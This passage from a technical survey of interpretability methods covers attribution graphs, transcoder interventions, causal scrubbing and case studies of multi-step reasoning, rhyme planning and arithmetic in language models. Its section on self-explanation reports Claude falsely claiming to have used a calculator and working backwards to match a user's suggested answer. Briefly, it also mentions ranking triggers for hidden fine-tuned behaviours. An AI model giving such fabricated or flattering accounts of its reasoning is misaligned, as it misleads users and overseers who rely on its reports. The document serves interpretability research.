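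In another experiment, researchers added the lens direction for "lightning" to the model's state while it read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model wrote "lightning" only when it had to name the thought. Until then, the lens would have shown a clear "lightning" with no visible effect.

Petrowitsch and colleagues saw something similar with a different readout, which ranks the words that a fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. The readout sometimes ranked the trigger for a hidden behaviour first or second. But it ranked the trigger just as high for a control model that had no hidden behaviour and was trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

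Blank and colleagues tested directly whether the concepts in the lens affected the models' answers. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token of the prompt and measured how often the model still answered correctly. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This is good evidence that the R-lens direction often contains something the answer depends on. But part of the difference could be due to how much of the state each removal takes away.

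The model can also use a concept that the lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. Its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. If they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage. *J-Space* discusses a similar example about Spanish, in which an intervention stopped the model from reporting the language or reasoning flexibly about it, but the model continued to process the language automatically. If "Texas" is missing from the lens on the Dallas prompt, the model may still have used a representation of Texas that the lens cannot read.

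## Testing a traced link by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so each arrow in it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test an arrow, a researcher changes some features while the original model runs on the prompt, then measures how later features and the output change. If the "Dallas" features raise the "Texas" features, and those raise the "say Austin" features, then turning down the "Dallas" features should lower the other two groups and make the output "Austin" less likely.

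The researcher can suppress a group of features, amplify it, or replace it with the features that were active on another prompt, such as one about Oakland. Replacement is the test least likely to succeed by chance, because almost any damage to the model can make "Austin" less likely, but few kinds of damage would make it answer "Sacramento".

### Editing a feature that writes to several layers

A per-layer transcoder feature writes to one layer, so a researcher only has to change what it adds there. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, and changing what it adds at each one as the model runs counts its effect twice.

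Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may add its 1 only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. In that case, subtracting 1 at layer 2 also stops layer 3 from adding its 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 makes the total change −3 instead of −2, and the excess can grow over more layers.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They run the model normally, record its MLP outputs, and choose a range of layers to edit. In a second run, they hold each MLP output in that range at

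$$y^{\ell}_{\mathrm{patched}} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},$$

where $y^\ell$ is the recorded output, $a_s$ is the feature's activity, $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what it writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of activity, and $M$ is the factor by which they multiply the activity. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it. In the example, removing the feature from layers 2 and 3 now gives −2, as it should. MLPs after the range run as usual.

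With constrained patching, MLPs inside the range can't react to the change. Iterative patching approximates their reactions by recomputing the features layer by layer within the range. But it uses the transcoder instead of the original MLPs, and each round adds more transcoder error. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing a graph.

### Which results could have come out differently

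Suppose feature A in layer 1 raises B in layer 5, B raises C in layer 9, and C promotes the answer. A researcher suppresses A in layers 1 to 4 and holds the attention patterns fixed. This sets every MLP output that feeds into B, so B must fall by almost exactly the amount in the graph, though normalization can make a small difference. Only the effects on C and the answer are evidence of whether the graph is right, because they depend on the original MLPs from layer 5 onward passing the change on.

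If the range instead ends at layer 8, B still falls, but the MLPs that would pass the drop on to C no longer respond. If the range covers every layer, the experiment does not test how the model reacts. Anyone reporting an intervention therefore needs to state where the range ended.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "Digital" in the acronym prompt, "say D_" fell, which was nearly certain in advance. The fall in "say DA_" when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics" was more informative, because "say DA_" lies further along the path.

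A graph also implies which parts of the model should stay the same when another part is changed. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph shows one path to the answer from his name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the group of features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

Changing the range of patched layers can also test a link. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" acts mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing it should therefore level off before the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range extends further, because the patch blocks more of those groups from responding. If the effect stayed at full strength up to the last layer, "Analytics" would probably be acting on the output directly.

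### Choices that make a test easier to pass

Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original value, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. When they add features from another prompt, they often make them much stronger than usual. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest in place. This explanation is plausible, but a transcoder feature is never negative without intervention, so the experiment may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

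The strength needed also depends on how the researcher formed the groups. In the acronym prompt, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one. Reversing "say _A" had a minor effect on the answer, and it took a factor of −5 to make the effect clear. Someone who saw only the −5 result would overestimate how much the model relies on that feature.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried different end layers and used the one with the largest effect. Trying many settings will sometimes produce a large effect by chance. With 15 settings and independent random noise, the largest result is on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias from this choice is probably smaller, but any control should go through the same search.

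Changing a whole group of features can hide which members matter. If one of six features produces the whole effect, the group passes the test, but the graph's arrows from the other five remain untested. Holding attention fixed also makes the test easier to pass, because the model can't respond by attending elsewhere. It tests the graph more cleanly, since the graph also leaves attention out, but it is a weaker test of what the model would do. Birardi and Paulo let attention respond in their swaps between states, so their successes are more convincing in this respect.

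### How well graphs predict changes in general

Individual case studies don't show how often a graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested features in bulk. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original activity. They compared these changes with the influence scores, which combine all the paths between two features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that pairs with more influence always showed larger effects.

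This agreement makes the graph a good guide to which links to test, but it doesn't show that the graph predicts the size or sign of an effect. Influence scores leave out the sign. Some of the agreement also comes from the test's design, because each patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects are nearly guaranteed.

A stricter check compares the original model with the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues changed both in the same way at one token and compared the resulting changes in their later states. One layer later, these changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. The two figures are consistent, because two changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

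The match between the two models got worse with every further layer. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size was far off, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. The test also froze attention in both models, so the gap is probably larger in normal use. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore much more reliable than a long chain, which is a problem for tracing multi-hop reasoning.

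#### A replication on image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in three models that generate images from text by removing noise step by step. For each graph, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model, let attention change in response, and measured the effect on the other 29.

| Model | Feature being explained | Graphs | Median Spearman correlation |
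|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 51 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 35 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 80 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 80 | 0.57 |

The method works about as well on such different models, which is encouraging, but the figures aren't directly comparable with 0.72 because the tests differ. Individual graphs also varied widely around the average, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. The strongest links were the most predictable. Among weaker links, pairs with similar scores could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The graphs for this model came from the case studies, so they were not a random sample.

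*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on conversations of two to six turns. The effect almost always had the predicted sign, and did so in at least 95% of cases on every graph. The test covered only the 40 strongest links per graph. Those links estimate how the model responds to small changes, and the test made a small change, so agreement in sign is a fairly easy test to pass. The correlation between link strength and effect size fell as conversations got longer.

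### When nothing happens

If the model still answers "Austin" after "Texas" is removed, the graph may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations. The probability of "Austin" could fall from 90% to 50% and still be the highest, so it is better to record the probability or the logit than just the answer. The direct path from Dallas may also be enough by itself, which the researcher can check by removing both paths together and then each one separately.

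When researchers remove part of a model, other parts may also seem to compensate, which is called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation is present before anything is removed. They asked four open models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the total effect on the answer. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they studied, 52 pushed against those neurons' signal in proportion to its strength.

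Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the right answer's score, a later neuron responds by subtracting a quarter of that, and everything else adds 2. The total is $4 - 1 + 2 = 5$. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, which leaves 2. The score falls by 3 rather than 4, even though no backup has switched on. The late feature in the Dallas graph that makes "Austin" less likely might work this way, but that would need its own test. Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions because they were linked to words like "true" and "false", so this kind of opposition may be less common elsewhere.

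The model may also contain real backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main circuit and looks for components that matter only after that circuit is gone. A graph of the normal run would correctly give these components little weight, because they matter little in that run.

Setting a unit to zero doesn't always remove its signal, either. Ahmad and colleagues compare each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's two activities and $\Delta$ is the partner's activity minus its own, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

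$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron the activity it has on the partner prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past a full swap. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which makes the "false" signal stronger. This is less of a problem for a transcoder feature, which is already at zero on most prompts.

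A measurement can also miss an effect completely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a change pushed the output below zero. A ReLU then set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

### When the right answer appears for the wrong reason

A positive result can mislead when the change pushes the model outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention commonly do this. In its constructed examples, an unnatural state activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted answer, so the test seems to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the frequency of this problem in practice as disputed. It also cites evidence that interactions distort the estimates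 more as the edited activity moves further from the original.

One safeguard is to measure how far the edited state lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, does this with

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

where $a$ is the edited activity, $\mu$ is the average over normal runs, and $\Sigma$ describes how activity usually varies. By default it flags distances above 2. That cutoff is risky in large spaces, since for a bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions an ordinary state has a distance of about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32. It is safer to take the cutoff from normal runs that were not used to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

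A successful intervention may also be weak evidence about the step in question. Some of the combinations that Birardi and Paulo tried in their state swaps change the features for the capital itself. Making the "say Sacramento" feature very strong should produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model ever uses California as an intermediate step. Changing only the state features is a much better test of whether it does.

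The side effects of changing a model also matter. Image models tend to draw some objects in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, and Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this by suppressing four features. One way of choosing the features left only 0.8% of objects red but destroyed the object in 75.8% of images.

### A stricter standard: causal scrubbing

Most of these experiments check whether changing a feature has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also checks whether changes that *shouldn't* matter really don't. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe two conditions:

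1. If an explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If it treats a unit as irrelevant, replacing its value with one from any other text must not affect performance.

For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could replace the activity of the "Texas" group with its activity on a prompt about Houston. If the group matters only because it represents the state, the model should still answer "Austin". The researcher could then give every feature outside the explanation its value from unrelated text. Most published graph diagrams would probably fail this second test because they leave out features necessary for the answer.

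Gao and colleagues say that their own circuits don't fully meet this standard, although they trained their models to have simple circuits. Only some tasks met the first condition. In early results, the second was much harder to satisfy than the test they used, which fixes each irrelevant unit at its average. Fixing units this way is a weaker test because it removes variation that the model might depend on. The average can also be an unnatural value. For example, a unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half averages 5, a value it never takes. The researchers reply that unnatural values should harm performance far more often than help it. They also removed only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

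Swapping activity between paired prompts also fails to test how the model uses what the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable in a piece of code holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap never tests the part of the circuit that copies the name. Likewise, swapping features between the Dallas and Oakland prompts can't show how the model uses the word "capital", which is in both.

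### A minimum protocol

Full causal scrubbing is too demanding for most graphs at present, but a few precautions would catch many of the problems above. Before running any intervention, the researcher should decide on the feature groups, their labels, the range of layers and the expected results, including what should not change. If people judge the output, they shouldn't know which version they are looking at. Mazur and colleagues had annotators compare images in this way, with a fixed set of answers. From one of their graphs, they predicted that reversing a feature that suppresses cats would not be enough to turn a dog into a cat, and it did not do so in any of 36 images.

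The researcher should then run the same test on other features as a control. Randomly chosen features should match the original group in number, layers and the size of the change, and the researcher should search just as hard for a setting that works for them. In Birardi and Paulo's state swaps, neither random features nor the most influential ones worked nearly as well as the labelled features. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a different control for an image classifier, replacing each removal with a random change of the same size.

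It also helps to compare the graph with a way of choosing features that takes less computation. In the colour experiment, features from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images and features chosen by co-activation in 76.7%, a difference that was not significant. The graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

Results should cover a range of intervention strengths, including zero and values that occur on real prompts. An effect that grows steadily within the normal range is much better evidence than one that appears only at −5 or at 20 times the usual activity. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the effects at three strengths and used them to predict the effects at strengths in between. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect. Beyond a full swap, the effects levelled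 off and the lines no longer fit.

Finally, the explanation has to work on prompts that weren't used to find it, preferably ones where it predicts something surprising. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models tracks nested lists in code by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

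## What the traces show about intermediate reasoning

Researchers have thoroughly tested only a few kinds of intermediate step. Much of the evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They settled their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of any interventions, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit a result. Other groups have since repeated parts of this work on open models, and how well the findings held up depends a good deal on the task.

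### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". On a separate path, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The two paths meet at "say Austin". A direct path also connects "Dallas" to "say Austin" without going through "Texas".

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. General damage to the model would be unlikely to have such selective effects.

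None of this rules out the shortcut, because turning down "Dallas" would weaken "Austin" either way. Swapping the state is a better test. The researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, while the prompt still said "Dallas". A model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin should have kept answering "Austin", but Claude answered "Sacramento".

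The state features can therefore determine the answer, but the swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through them. A strong enough "California" signal might override a shortcut that normally contributes much of the support for the answer. The second step may also be less like a fact lookup than it appears in the diagram. If "Texas" makes every Texan city more likely and "say a capital" makes every capital more likely, "Austin" comes out on top because both make it more likely. Texas would still be an intermediate step, but the model would be combining two separate effects instead of retrieving "the capital of Texas".

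The researchers also swapped in places that aren't US states, but these needed a stronger injection to change the answer. The researchers suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism, which would mean that part of it is specific to US states. These swaps are also weaker evidence, because a very strong signal for a place could bring up its capital by association alone.

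Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They found "Texas" features at the word "Dallas" and multiplied their activity by −4, then set the "California" features to ten times their original activity. They published probabilities for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
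| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| "Sacramento" | at most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| "San" | at most 3.6% | 11.2% |

"San" is probably the start of a name like San Francisco. Its rise fits the idea that "California" features promote Californian cities in general. The injection was very strong, though, so the result is better evidence of what these features can do than of how much the model normally depends on them.

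### The same step without a transcoder

Both experiments used a transcoder to find "Texas". Dallas and Texas often occur together in text, so a transcoder could conceivably learn a Texas feature that the model doesn't use as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem when they used RelP to trace the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Researchers wrote 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. For the Dallas question, they kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used the same categories for Claude.

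Some of the labels fit their neurons only loosely. The "Dallas" group has two neurons: one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The descriptions are therefore better evidence for a Texas step than for one specific to Dallas.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. The researchers chose which factor to report for each group, so the sizes of the effects are not very informative.

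Their other test covered all 50 questions and changed only one neuron from the "say a capital" group. Scaling that neuron's activity to between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. When the model answers "Texas" after being asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has worked out the state but failed to go on to the capital. It would have no obvious reason to make this mistake if it had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, although the word "state" in the question may also make it more likely to name one.

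The agreement with the Claude results matters because the two studies used models from different companies, different units and different ways of calculating the links, so an error in one transcoder can't explain both results. However, the people who sorted the neurons already knew which six groups to look for, and they left out over 90% of the neurons in the circuit. This makes the match between the diagrams less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the single-neuron result.

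### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Texas is an intermediate step the model needs to produce the next word. In poetry, an intermediate step can also be a word the model has already chosen but won't write until several words later.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before Claude had written any of that line, rhyme features activated by "it" had in turn activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to write most of the line before looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

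To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features aren't active anywhere else, so suppressing them elsewhere should have little effect. Adding "green" elsewhere didn't change the final word either, which is more telling.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, as in "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to something that could lead to "habit". When the researchers had Claude rewrite the whole line with a different planned word, the sentence structure changed too. This is stronger evidence of planning than the rhyme itself, because a model that picked its last word only on reaching it would not fit the earlier words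 to it.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," so the injection evidently overrode the rhyme. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

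The 70% measures how often Claude follows an injected plan, not how often it plans without help. The researchers found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied, and Claude may have improvised the rest.

### Which open models plan

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Suppose an "Austin" feature is active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing the feature prevents the model from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. Backward planning would also require the feature to help produce "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

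One experiment tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model needs to already represent "accountant". The attribution graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an", mostly through "say a/an" features.

Setting the planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Neither change did much when the correct word was "a", which is more common and so probably needs no plan. Multiplying random features didn't help.

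The "accountant" feature seems to raise "an" mostly through other features, not just because it happens to point in a direction that also raises "an". When the researchers changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only this direct effect remained, the effects became much weaker. The model also probably isn't just treating "an accountant" as a single unit, because the larger models planned in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where they have to work out the number before choosing "is" or "are", and "is 1" is hard to see as a stock phrase.

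Qwen3 14B's couplets rhymed about 60% of the time, but its graphs mostly show little planning as it writes the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition. To test the second, they removed the last word from each new line and had the model complete it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line, so the altered wording hadn't made that rhyme any more likely.

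| Qwen3 model | Choosing "a" or "an" | Couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always "a", and planning features seldom active | Rhyme less often |
| 4B | "An" sometimes, with far more planning features active on successes | Rhyme less often than the largest models |
| 8B | More often right than 4B, with the same pattern of features | New rhyme can take hold, little backward planning |
| 14B | Correct on over 80% of "an" cases | New rhyme can take hold, little backward planning |

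The 14B model sometimes prepared for a short phrase. For instance, a "say night" feature could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that these features belong to a planning mechanism still emerging at this size, and that larger models may plan short phrases more reliably.

#### Is the line break special?

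Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a planning site like Claude's in three families of open models, without using transcoders. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at the line break. The probes worked better there than at the words that followed, especially in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, and checked whether the model's rhyme changed.

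Replacing the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma 3 27B, which produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. This estimate comes from five pairs of prompts, with results ranging from 40% to 90%. In the model's early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, that influence moves to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though the probes could read the rhyme there.

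The Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one, so size alone can't explain which models use the line break. The Gemma result shows less than the Claude result. It shows that the rhyming sound passes through the line break, but not that the model has chosen a word by then or is writing towards it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the "rabbit" steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked at only one position here too, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. An intervention there can change the output directly, even if the model has not planned the rhyme. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the models write a whole line, the injected word usually became the first word of the line and did not change the rhyme.

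This test used features that promote a particular output word, because Jacopin had no attribution graphs to find planning features with. It could have missed a plan that the model represents in another way. A further test avoided that problem by replacing the model's entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that the Claude finding doesn't extend to models this small with these transcoders, not that it is wrong.

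In contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it studied. It finds that these signs increase with model size and with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and that the positions involved differ between models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Models commonly carry a rhyming sound forward, but there is much less evidence that models other than Claude choose the last word early and build the line around it.

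### Adding 36 and 59

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude shows two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". Neither path gives the answer by itself, but if "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

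The interventions support this split. When researchers suppressed the features for either number's last digit, the rest of the last-digit path weakened and the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature group spread the model's answers over a range of about five, as one would expect if the rough-size path still worked.

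The individual wrong answers are harder to explain. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model answer 98 with high confidence, and suppressing the "ends in 9" features made it answer 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The 98 may therefore be a coincidence. There may be no neat rule for which wrong digit appears, because the researchers set the features to the negative of their normal values, which no ordinary prompt does. In both cases, the tens digit stayed the same when the last-digit path was disturbed.

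Text that contains no explicit addition is a better test of the "6 + 9" feature. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 should have appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. These examples make it unlikely that the feature merely recognizes the layout of a sum.

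The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The graph shows "4 + 5" features promoting "9" as the output, but other features respond to the form of the expression and help to make 9 an input to the multiplication instead.

It is still unclear whether the model uses separate lookup features or whether transcoders have split a smoother representation of numbers into pieces. The paths and their effects could be real in either case.

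#### A case with a known answer

GPT-2 small is a rare case where a trace can be compared with a mechanism that researchers had already found by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a later year. A 2023 study had identified neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In 2025, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a cross-layer transcoder would find the same mechanism.

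The traces partly showed a comparison between years. The most influential features were active before large numbers and promoted later years. But some of them hardly depended on the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature responded only to a starting year of 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. One fairly influential feature even promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

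The researchers selected the features from the graph of a single prompt, and they suggest that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature's direct effect on the output separately, so features that work properly only in combination could look odd. Even so, researchers can find relevant parts of a mechanism with a trace and still be misled about the rule those parts follow.

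Other small-model replications in 2025 were more straightforward. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays" and found separate paths for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish features, the model continued in English, still about basketball. In their 2025 review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often simpler and some parts of the graphs remained unreadable or missing.

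### When the model explains itself

After Claude answered 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the result. It described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer showed the same two paths as before and nothing like carrying. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately.

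That explanation came after the answer. Models also write their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought, and these written steps might be the actual computation that leads to the answer. The researchers compared the written steps with the attribution graph in three cases.

In the first case, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote. When the researchers added a wrong suggested answer to the prompt and varied that answer, Claude computed 8 each time and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

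In another case, Claude needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that Claude was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. The conclusion that Claude guessed is weaker than the one about the square root because it relies on the absence of a calculation from the graph, and graphs miss a lot.

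The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which would give exactly 4 when multiplied by 5 in the next step. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, which means Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

The answer alone could not have shown this. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place and could have come from a genuine rough calculation. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8, which a genuine calculation wouldn't explain. When the researchers varied the answer suggested by the user, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested one. This last test is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on the transcoder.

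Like other standard attribution graphs, this one doesn't show why Claude attended to the suggestion. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. Backward reasoning would be harder to recognize in a long chain of thought if they didn't know which hint to look for.

### What a few chosen prompts can prove

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", and one good case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The "rabbit" experiments are good evidence against the idea that a language model can only choose one word at a time with no regard for later ones. The Dallas experiments count against the idea that models answer all multi-step questions from memorized sentences.

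The traces don't show how often the model uses intermediate steps, because the researchers chose their examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which tracing had worked, and they call these a biased sample. The model may also have used intermediate steps on the prompts where tracing failed. The bias probably favours short prompts whose intermediate step has a simple name, such as Texas.

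Research with other methods suggests that models often do not follow the two-step route. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models persistently fail to combine two questions that they answer correctly on their own. According to earlier studies it cites, a model often retrieves the intermediate fact but does not use it in later layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without direct shortcuts between the first and last facts.

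To estimate how often a model uses the intermediate fact, researchers would have to choose a representative set of questions in advance, apply the same swap to each, and report every question where they couldn't find the features. The 50-question neuron experiment comes closest, but all its questions are about state capitals.

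## When the trace shows a route the model did not take

In the Dallas graph, one path goes through Texas and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. The direct path could be a real shortcut in Claude, or it could be a two-step path that the transcoder merged into one. We can't tell which from the graph alone, because a transcoder learns only to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, and different steps can produce the same outputs, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the transcoder's steps match the model's. They point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might use different steps from the model, and could then make large errors on unfamiliar text.

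### A two-step network that becomes one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, give a small example where the right answer is known. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

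$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which gives the final answer:

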